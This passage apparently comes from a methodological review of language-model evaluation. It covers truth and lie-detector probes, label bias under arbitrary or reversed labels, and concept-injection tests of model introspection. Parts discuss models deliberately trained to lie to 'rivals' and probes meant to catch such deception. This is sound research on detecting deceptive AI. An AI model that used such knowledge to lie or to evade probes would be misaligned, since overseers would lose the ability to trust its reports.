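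A probe can also track the model's own judgement of an answer when that judgement is wrong. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using math problems and questions about film actors. Four models answered each question several times and judged their own answers. Lu trained probes on correctness alone in one subject, then tested them in the other on wrong answers that the model had confidently endorsed and right answers that it had confidently rejected. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

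In a further test on multiple-choice questions, Lu had the models give their judgments as "X" or "Y" instead of "Yes" or "No", and averaged over both assignments of the letters. A direction fitted to the models' judgments still carried over better than one fitted to correctness in all 16 comparisons, 12 of them clearly, so the words "Yes" and "No" don't explain the difference. Because Lu deliberately selected confident mistakes, the results don't show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. They also don't count against Jang and colleagues, who set out to read the model's judgment and not the truth. But someone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector needs to know whether it tracks the model's judgment or the truth.

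Many existing lie detectors seem not to track whether an answer is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on cases where the correct answer breaks an instruction. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes usually ranked the false answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. They apparently treated obedience to the instruction as a sign of truth. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but ranked every pair backwards in another.

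Two of these probes were each built from a single question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the state for one answer ("yes" or "no") from the state for the other. They could not reliably separate true answers from false ones that the model gave while playing a character, such as a flat-earther. One reason may be that the result also includes the difference between the words "yes" and "no", which cannot be removed using only one question.

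Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when the truth was "Yes". This broke the usual correlation between answering truthfully and following instructions, and the new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket test and 0.976 on role-played answers. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to handle that kind of test. Other hidden correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such correlates but scored 0.171 on role-played answers.

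Asking a model to evaluate a statement can change what a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. But instructions that asked for "TRUE or FALSE" gave directions closely aligned with those from yes/no questions, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that the choice of symbols matters little. A probe trained on bare statements may still fail when the prompt asks the model to evaluate them.

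### Readable does not mean used

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changes. Ding and Zhang moved the state along the direction their method had found, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Ding and Zhang had more success when they replaced the whole state. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and overwrote the state at the last position with one from a question it had got right. This corrected 24 of the answers, while a random replacement corrected 13. They made the replacement after the final layer, where the state at the last position fully determines the next token, so the model gave its answer to the other question. Ding and Zhang take the result as evidence that the state contains enough information to produce the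 right answer, but the 24 corrections show only how often the other question's answer was also correct for the original question.

Jang and colleagues' intervention is more convincing because they made it at 75% of the model's depth, and random directions had almost no effect. But it changed verdicts only modestly. Moving the state from one standard deviation below the original to one above it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 points with "Yes" and "No", and by 2.7 points when "B" meant correct.

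Jayabahu found a sharper contrast between reading the secret bit and controlling the answer. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, one direction recovered the bit perfectly, but adding it to the model's state made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Qwen2.5-14B model that also lied to rivals, a much larger push made 57% of answers truthful when the bit was 1. This doesn't prove that the model uses the bit to decide, because applying the same push on every trial may only make the answer "1" more likely. In the one-line model, that would change b but not g.

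## What is lost when labels are arbitrary or reversed?

An experimenter who distrusts "yes" and "no" can replace them with arbitrary labels. If accuracy then falls, the old words may have been inflating it, or the model may be bad at using the new ones. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on how the experimenter conveys the new labels' meaning to the model.

A prompt can state what an arbitrary label means, as in "If the review is positive, output 'foo'; if it is negative, output 'bar'," so that the model only has to apply the rule. Or it can show a few reviews marked "foo" or "bar", so that the model has to infer the rule. Reversed labels also conflict with the words' ordinary meanings, whether the prompt states the reversal or only shows it in examples.

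### When the prompt states the meaning

A capable model performs almost as well with arbitrary labels if the prompt explains them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, tested this on nine two-class datasets, including film reviews, duplicate questions and textual entailment. Their prompts gave a rule for the labels but no examples. They compared ordinary labels with the pairs "foo" and "bar", "sfo" and "lax", and "lake" and "river", using each pair both ways round.

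Models with up to 30 billion parameters did worse with the arbitrary labels. The gap shrank as models grew and almost vanished for the strongest OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4. The gap is an average, so individual answers can still change when it is small, as they did for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 when Satla and Nagaraj moved the letters.

Further training can weaken a model's ability to follow a stated rule. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained two Llama chat models to accept images as well, then gave them the same kind of text-only test. Scores generally fell after the training, whether the labels were ordinary, arbitrary or reversed, but they fell less when the training data included instructions about the format of the answer.

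Part of this drop may come from longer answers. The scoring measures word overlap, so a model that writes "the movie review is positive" instead of just "positive" gets 0.4 out of 1. Either way, an experimenter who compares a model before and after training could mistake a change in how it follows label rules for a change in the ability under test.

### When the model has only examples

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models from OpenAI and Google on seven tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and entailment, without stating the rule. They gave the models 16 examples per class, with only the headings "Input" and "Output". Replacing the ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar" lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On the entailment dataset RTE, versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters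 stayed near chance with arbitrary labels, while the 540-billion version scored well above chance.

The choice of symbols mattered less than model size. The largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, usually had similar accuracy whether the labels were "foo" and "bar", digits, letters or the names of fruit.

Models also pick up from the examples which answers are allowed. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models (models not trained as assistants) with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw eight labeled examples, then classified short descriptions of cats and dogs. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the set was balanced. Qwen3-8B got none of the dog descriptions right when all eight examples were cats, but 42% when one of the eight was a dog.

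Liu also labeled the examples with a random mixture of five words, including "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They treated the labels in the examples as the list of possible answers, even though the labels followed no rule. This is a reasonable way to read such a prompt, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to recognize a dog.

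Liu's evidence that they did recognize it comes from reading out a prediction at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, "dog" ranked above "cat" for nearly every dog description, even when every example was labeled "cat". This preference disappeared by layer 14. But Liu measured accuracy only on dog descriptions. Middle layers that ranked "dog" above "cat" for any input would get the same score, so the result could reflect a bias toward the word "dog".

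### A label is also part of the task description

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews. Two are favorable reviews of comedies, marked "foo", and two are unfavorable reviews of thrillers, marked "bar". The model must then label an unfavorable review of a comedy. No reader could know the right label, because the examples fit a rule about opinion and a rule about genre equally well. If the labels were "positive" and "negative", the answer would clearly be "negative". Ordinary words may introduce bias, but they also make the task clear.

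More examples can make up for this loss. Imagine 100 properties that might define the classes, each splitting the reviews in half independently of the others (these numbers are invented). A wrong property fits *k* examples by luck with probability 2^(1−k), since either half could be "foo". The expected number of wrong properties that still fit is therefore

99 × 2^(1−k)

which is about 12 after four examples, 0.8 after eight and 0.003 after 16. Real properties overlap and models are imperfect learners, so they will need more examples than this.

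Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, also found that the effect of the labels depended on the number of examples. They used Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, to detect posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services. The labels were "benign" and "illicit", the same two words reversed, or abstract symbols such as "0" and "1". With fewer than 16 examples, the ordinary labels worked best and the others did poorly. With 32 or more, the abstract and reversed labels did as well as the ordinary ones or slightly better.

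Abstract names did not catch up when the model had to sort the texts into 13 categories, such as gambling, weapons and hacking. Ordinary names were much better at every number of examples. One reason may be that 32 examples, spread evenly, give 16 for each of two classes but only two or three for each of 13. The model also has to keep track of many more arbitrary pairings of names and categories.

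Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked on the "foo" and "bar" experiments, measured how far a task description can replace meaningful labels. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, they tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, on eleven tasks with four examples per class. They used either meaningful or arbitrary labels, with or without a task description. They then repeated the test after symbol tuning, which is further training on 22 datasets with arbitrary symbols as labels and no task descriptions. The table gives average accuracy, where chance is 42.4%.

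| Model | Description and meaningful labels | Meaningful labels only | Description only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 63.9% | 61.6% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 74.3% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 50.5% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 82.2% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| The same, after symbol tuning | 84.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 63.6% |

Switching to arbitrary labels lowered the largest model's score by 11.5 points when the prompt described the task and by 19.3 points when it did not. So the description and the labels convey some of the same information, and removing both lowers the score most. With arbitrary labels, the smallest model scored at chance even when the prompt described the task. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that the model couldn't do the tasks at all, although it scored 63.9% with ordinary words as labels.

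The last row suggests that the losses with and without a task description have different causes. When the prompt described the task, symbol tuning reduced the largest model's loss from arbitrary labels from 11.5 to 4.4 points, so most of the original loss was probably due to poor binding, which the tuning improved. Without a description, the loss fell only from 19.3 to 15.2 points, presumably because four examples per class often leave the task unclear.

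In the extreme case, nothing tells the model what a label means. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a small Russian model that picks from a list of options supplied with each request. The model sorted 1,000 requests by subject, such as alarms or weather, with five options each time. It got 96% right when the options were ordinary Russian words, but only 27% when they were unexplained three-letter codes. Guessing would get 20% right.

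An earlier version of the model scored 63% with office jargon borrowed from English, and the later version, whose training included several wordings of each label, scored 86%. The two versions scored almost the same with the codes. Training on varied wordings had helped the model recognize unfamiliar words for familiar subjects, but it could not teach the model which subject a code stood for. The codes still stood for real subjects, unlike the labels in experiments that redefine categories at random.

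### When the word already means the opposite

Reversed labels create a conflict for a model much like the one psychologists have long studied in people with the Stroop task. People see the word "blue" printed in red and have to name the color of the ink, but the word's meaning interferes. Jang and colleagues' probes worked with new symbols but often failed when "No" meant correct, which suggests that this conflict is more disruptive than unfamiliarity alone.

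Li and colleagues' results agree with this. GPT-4's average accuracy was 15.7 points lower with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, but barely lower with arbitrary labels. For the largest model in each family, swapping "0" and "1" lowered accuracy least, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered it more, and swapping the dataset's own label names lowered it most.

When the datasets' own label names were swapped, GPT-4 and ChatGPT averaged about 50% accuracy over the nine datasets. Li and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, but the results on individual datasets don't fit that description. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 5 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews, but by 99 points on SICK, a set of sentence pairs labeled "entailment" or "contradiction". A 99-point drop means that accuracy went from at least 99% to at most 1%, whereas a guessing model would still get about half of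 the answers right. GPT-4 had evidently judged nearly every pair correctly and then used the two words in their ordinary sense, ignoring the instruction.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score well above chance, mainly by improving results on the entailment datasets, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than with ordinary labels. Li and colleagues suggest that scores fall more on entailment than on sentiment because entailment takes more reasoning. This is plausible, but each dataset had its own label names, so "entailment" may just be harder to use with its meaning reversed than "positive".

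When the prompt shows the reversal only through examples, whether a model follows it again depends on the model's size. Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score badly. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers, so it followed the examples most of the time.

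Training on instructions made models less likely to follow examples with reversed labels. Given such examples, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below 50%. Symbol tuning partly undid this effect, raising Flan-PaLM's success at following reversed labels by 26.5 to 34.0 percentage points depending on model size, though the average afterwards was still not significantly better than chance.

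Other researchers also found reversals hard to teach by example. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even with the maximum number of examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

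### Can small models learn a reversal at all?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) asks whether models can learn reversed labels from examples in the prompt, and answers "decisively no" for models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Krishna Kumar tested eight models on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", is the share of answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and it was exactly zero for every model. But no answer can match both labels, because they are different words, so even a model that had learned the reversal perfectly would score zero.

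In the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 92.5% of SST-2 reviews after eight correctly labeled examples. After eight examples with reversed labels, it gave the true label for 47.4% and the reversed one for 52.6%. The reversed examples changed a large share of the answers but did not reliably reverse them. We can't tell from these totals whether the model's answers varied on every review or whether it followed some sets of examples and ignored others.

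The prompt's instruction also conflicted with its examples. The instruction was to classify each review as "POS" or "NEG", with no mention of a reversal, so the reversed labels in the examples could easily look like mistakes. A model that gave the true label was arguably following the instruction.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two sets of results are compatible and the disagreement is mostly about what counts as learning. Wang and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that all of them learned from examples with reversed labels, measuring learning as improvement over a prompt with no examples. Without examples, a model uses words in their ordinary sense and gets most reversed answers wrong, so it can improve a lot and still do no better than chance. By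 that measure, Krishna Kumar's Llama also learned, going from about 10% of reversed answers correct without examples to 52.6% with eight.

The number of examples may matter more than Krishna Kumar's conclusion implies. Mistral-7B is well within that study's range of model sizes, and in Wu and colleagues' test it did about as well with reversed labels as with ordinary ones once it had 32 examples. That test doesn't settle the question, because it had only two classes and "illicit" may be easier to reverse than "positive", but it does show that failure with eight examples is weak evidence about what a small model can learn.

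Fine-tuning works better than prompting when labels are reversed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task where Gemma-2 27B reads a list of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. With only examples in the prompt, the model performed very poorly. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved performance a great deal, especially when each training prompt also contained other examples. Adding a sentence saying that all the answers were reversed gave the fine-tuned models another large improvement.

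Some of the benefit is unrelated to label reversal. Across 23 reasoning tasks with ordinary labels, this model averaged 81.8% with the combined method and 64.2% with examples in the prompt alone. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so an experimenter who wants to know what the original model can judge would be testing a different one.

Bornschein and colleagues noticed that, with few examples, the methods that put examples in the prompt scored below chance on the reversed task, while plain fine-tuning stayed closer to 50%. The lower-scoring models were better at the task. They could follow the steps but had not yet learned that the labels were reversed, so their correct judgments produced wrong answers.

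If a model does worse when labels are reversed, that can be evidence that the words mean something to it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed models' internal states in two ways and used examples to teach the models a name for each. Qwen models did better with the correct names than with swapped ones. Swapping them would have made no difference if the names were arbitrary to the models. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B stayed around chance.

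### An easy task as a control

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% with "yes" and "no" to 60% with "cat" and "dog" (these figures are invented). To check whether the model can use the new labels, an experimenter can pair them with very easy questions, such as whether 9 is larger than 2. The format should stay the same, and the model should score close to 100% on the easy questions with "yes" and "no".

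Let *p* be accuracy on the real task with the original words and *c* be accuracy on the easy task with the new ones. Since the model almost always knows the easy answer, *c* is roughly how often it attaches the right label to its judgment. If that rate carries over to the real task and nothing else changes, then

expected accuracy = c·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The second term covers cases in which a wrong judgment and a wrong label cancel out.

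| Easy task, new labels | Expected on the real task | Observed on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 58% | 60% |
| 99% | 84% | 60% |

In the first row, trouble with the labels accounts for the whole drop in score. The model cannot use "cat" and "dog" reliably, so the 60% is not evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. In the second row, the model uses the labels almost perfectly on the easy task. Trouble with them would explain only about one point of the 25-point drop, so the original words were probably raising the score.

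That help may have been legitimate, because the words told the model what the task was, as in the film review example. Or it may only have come from a label bias that happened to match the answer key. If 85% of the right answers were "yes", a model that always said "yes" would score 85%. The control doesn't show which happened. To find out, an experimenter could check whether the answer key is balanced, then describe the task fully in the prompt with the arbitrary labels and see whether accuracy recovers.

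A score of 62% on the easy task is also ambiguous. The model might attach labels almost at random, or it might be strongly biased toward "cat". If it answered "cat" every time that was right and 76% of the time when "dog" was right, it would still score 62%. AUROC would help distinguish a bias from poor binding.

The control's biggest weakness is that it assumes *c* carries over. Binding may be harder when the question is harder, so a model could use "cat" and "dog" perfectly for simple arithmetic but mix them up after a difficult judgment. The second row would look the same, and the experimenter would wrongly blame the original words.

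GPT-4's results with reversed labels show how badly the assumption can fail. A researcher who used the film reviews as a control would have seen a loss of 5 points and expected a similar loss for the sentence pairs, where it was 99. Ordinary accuracy would not have predicted this either, since GPT-4 got at least 99% of the sentence pairs right with the usual labels. So a control task should not only be easy but also resemble the real one in the kind of judgment and the number of labels. Control tasks may be less misleading with arbitrary labels than with reversed ones, but the averages that Li and colleagues give for arbitrary labels don't show how much the loss varied between tasks.

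If the model has to learn the labels from examples, an easy task also prevents failures caused by not identifying the rule. A few sums make a rule like "larger" or "smaller" obvious, but a model may not recognize entailment from a few pairs of sentences. If it doesn't, it will fail however well it can bind a label to an answer.

*ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing models that handle images and text, uses a measure that doesn't need a separate easy task. This measure, the match ratio, is the share of questions on which the model's answer under the new labels corresponds to its own original answer, right or wrong. In the invented example, with accuracies of 85% and 60% on a two-choice test, the match ratio could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so at least a quarter of the answers must have changed.

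The match ratio is measured on the real questions, so it reflects any binding errors that become more common as the questions get harder. It also reflects answers that would have changed even if the labels had stayed the same, so an experimenter needs to repeat an identical prompt for comparison, as in Satla and Nagaraj's test. A low ratio is easiest to interpret when both versions of the prompt fully describe the task and the meaning of each label. The original words then give the model little extra information, so poor binding becomes the more likely explanation.

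## Does answering "yes" show that a model has noticed a change in itself?

Researchers can use a probe to measure a model's internal state from the outside. Some have also asked whether the model itself can report on that state, for example by answering "yes" when they have tampered with it. But the tampering may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested nine Claude models with a method called concept injection:

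1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", record its internal state just before the reply, and subtract the average state for the same request with other words. The result is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
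4. On injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's state at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

A trial counted as a success if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, with that layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the released models made no false claims in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

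Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model has noticed a change, because adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether there was an injected thought. Much of the case for introspection depends on the "yes" answer, because nothing about bread leads directly to "yes", so the model would seem to need some internal sign that its state was unusual.

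To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. In another check, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still had a detection rate of 18% in 50 trials.

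Another of Lindsey's results shows that a "yes" alone can be weak evidence that a model has noticed a change in itself. When the prompt left out the explanation and only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

### A bias that appears only when "yes" is right

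Ordinary label bias shifts the model's answers equally on every trial, so it doesn't affect AUROC, and calibration can subtract it. But concept injection may itself push the model toward "yes". That push would occur only on injection trials, where "yes" is correct, so accuracy and AUROC could both rise even if the model had noticed nothing.

Researchers can measure such a push with a control question, such as "Is the Earth flat?", whose right answer is "no" with or without an injection. If D(q) is the logit difference for question q, the baseline-corrected shift is

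Δ(q) = D(q) with injection − D(q) without injection

and the net signal is

Δ(detection question) − Δ(control question)

A push that affects both questions equally gives a net signal of zero.

Lindsey reported the control as a rate of "yes" answers, which can hide a large shift in D. As an invented example, suppose D is −3 for the detection question and −12 for the flat Earth question, and injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "yes" rises to 73% for the detection question but only to 0.03% for the flat Earth question. Someone who counted answers would conclude that injection affects only the detection question.

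### Testing the objection with factual questions

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) found this pattern in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. As the injection grew stronger, D rose in much the same way for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Yet at middle strengths, the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way.

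Godet's plots compare the detection question with a single control question, and the injected vector came from a single pair of greetings, one with capital letters and one without. A commenter who tried other vectors on Gemma 2 found that injecting "sandwich" clearly separated the two questions, but injecting "water" did not.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a larger test on Llama 3.1 8B, using eight layers and five injection strengths. Across the 40 settings, the shifts for the detection question and the factual controls correlated at 0.999. The net signal, which is the difference between the two shifts, averaged only −0.01 logits, so the high correlation was not hiding a consistent gap between them. For the strongest injection at the first layer, the shifts were 3.19 and 3.22.

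Without an injection, D for the detection question was −3.96. A shift of 3.19 raises it to −0.77, so the model would still usually have answered "no". Hahami and colleagues calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3% for this setting by counting any rise in D above its baseline as a detection. Moving the threshold is a reasonable correction for ordinary label bias, but here it made a general shift toward "yes" look like nearly perfect introspection.

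*Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open-weight models and found less consistent results. The net signal averaged 0.013 logits across models, but it was +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. The study gives a 95% interval of −0.14 to +0.16 for the average, but if the 14 models were treated as the sample, differences this large would make the interval extend at least one logit to either side. The average is therefore of little use for predicting the net signal in another model.

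The study proposes that injection pulls D toward zero, making the model less sure of the answer it would have given. Questions with a strongly negative D moved toward "yes", and questions with a strongly positive D moved toward "no". For example, injection pushed Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B toward "no" on obvious questions such as "Is the Earth round?", which a general preference for "yes" can't explain. Some models didn't fit the pattern well, and Mistral-123B moved toward "yes" on the same obvious questions.

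If injection pulls D toward zero, the net signal can mislead in either direction. The invented figures below assume that injection halves every D and that the model notices nothing.

| Question | D without injection | D with injection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Control with a firm "no" | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| Control with a hesitant "no" | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The net signal is −3 with the firm control, which could hide real introspection, and +1.5 with the hesitant control, which looks like introspection. The subtraction is fair only if the control and detection questions start with about the same D. Differences in starting D may explain some of the large positive and negative scores. The close match in Llama 3.1 8B looks more like a constant push toward "yes", unless both kinds of question started from a similar D.

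### Ending the injection before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so the vector could affect the answer only through the stored results of the model's earlier processing.

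With a plain explanation of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that described how a model might access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

For questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this doesn't rule out a general push toward "yes". These questions start with probabilities near 0% or 100%, where even a large change in D barely changes the probability. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of about 4.4 in D. The same increase would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, which is within the range that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed.

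Questions with less certain answers are a better test, and responses to them shifted more. Responses shifted by up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the prompts, responses to the confusing questions shifted more than responses to the detection question, but with the document about introspection, the detection question had the largest shift.

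A test with random noise gives stronger evidence that the model responded to more than a disturbance. Across 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of answering "yes" to the detection question by an average of 21.1 points, while random vectors of the same size raised it by 0.24. Lindsey's random vectors had more effect, producing detections in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

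The accuracy of the reports depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached its highest accuracy, 84%, with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and a block of Latin filler text. Without the filler, accuracy was 68%. Filler text can hardly teach a model about introspection, so it may have changed the model's threshold for saying "yes". The document about introspection clearly had this effect on Llama 3.3 70B, raising its false positive rate to 97% and lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

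### "Yes" to having hands

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that more closely resemble the detection question. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. There were no false positives in the trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

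They first asked 20 simple questions whose right answer was "no". Injection rarely changed a "no" to a "yes", so there was little sign that it pushes models toward "yes" in general. Without an injection, Qwen wrongly answered "yes" when they asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it remembered previous conversations. With an injection, it answered "yes" to these questions only 51.5% and 54.0% of the time. This fits the idea that injection makes both "yes" and "no" answers less certain, although they asked each question only once without an injection.

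The researchers then kept the structure of the detection prompt but changed its subject. In one version, the experimenter claimed to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands, and to do so on half of the trials. During an injection at one setting, Qwen reported having hands in 29% of coherent replies. At the same setting, it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

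These rates were always lower than the detection rate at the same settings, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some introspection remains. This seems reasonable, but the controls show that a prompt about strange interventions can produce many false "yes" answers where simple factual questions produce almost none. A different absurd question might have come closer to the detection rate.

In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen and Llama whether an injection had taken place in a different model. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about as often as they did about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers, they answered "yes" much more often about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as a sign that the models had direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in that reading when longer prompts about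 the model itself also gave low detection rates. The prompt about the other model had been longer too, so its length could explain the gap.

The models' answers also seemed to depend little on which concept the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. In the 14-model study, models asked about an injected thought of oceans answered "yes" about equally often whether the vector represented oceans or something unrelated, such as masquerades.

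When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen's reply, the detection rate changed little, but for vectors added at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names may therefore come mostly from the vector's continuing effect on the words the model writes. If so, a correct name after "yes" is only weak evidence that the model detected the injection.

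Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' best evidence against a general push toward "yes" comes from reading out a prediction at every layer. Even when a model finally denied an injection, its middle layers often favored "yes" far more than without one. On the factual questions, injection usually left the balance unchanged or moved it toward "no". They also found a signal that was strong late in the model but faded in the last two or three layers, so counting only final answers could miss some detections. However, the comparison with factual questions has the same weakness as before, since they resemble the detection question much less than the questions about hands and cows do.

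### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce the answer. Before the model was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. After that training, it made no false claims with the original prompt or two variants, but two other prompts produced more false positives.

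The researchers split the model's activity into features, which are patterns that often have a recognizable meaning. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" when there is no injection. An injection activates many earlier features, which switch the gates off.

Several interventions suggest that the model answers "yes" because the gates no longer support its usual "no". Resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In prompts without an injection, setting the gates to the values they would have had during one produced false detections up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

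Two findings count against the simplest version of the objection, in which a concept vector happens to point partly toward "yes". If that were the explanation, the opposite vector would point toward "no". Macar and colleagues took differences between pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and in 23.3% of the pairs both the difference and its opposite triggered a detection. Lindsey also found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals.

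Injecting vectors in many directions might cause a general loss of confidence, and these results don't rule that out. Many of the gates respond to text that comes before or inside negative answers, so they may make "no" more likely on other questions too. If injection also switches them off when the question is whether 1+1=3, they are part of the general effect that Godet described. If it switches them off only for the detection question, they look much more like part of a mechanism for introspection.

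Macar and colleagues also argue that models can detect more than they normally report. When they removed the direction in the model's states associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. These rates give the altered model a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. The original model would have the same d′ if its true false-positive rate were about 0.1%, which could easily appear as 0% in an experiment. The alteration may therefore have only lowered the threshold for saying "yes".

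When the researchers added the same trained vector on every trial, with or without an injection, detection of new concepts rose by 74.7 points with no false positives. A constant addition can do this if the model's scores already separate the two kinds of trial but its threshold for answering "yes" is too high. That would support the claim of an underreported ability, but we still wouldn't know whether the scores differ because the model has noticed something or because injection weakens its tendency to answer "no".

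### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can avoid a push toward "yes" by asking a question whose answers don't include it. Godet did this in a follow-up to the first post, and Macar and colleagues report that the model still performed better than chance. Hahami and colleagues used two tasks of this kind with Llama 3.1 8B.

In the localization task, the prompt lists ten short sentences, and the experimenters inject a concept into the model's states for only one of them. The prompt also includes the start of the model's reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and the correct next token is the number of that sentence. The experimenters inject the concept into each sentence in turn, so a preference for one number doesn't improve accuracy. Accuracy reached 88% at the best setting, while chance is 10%.

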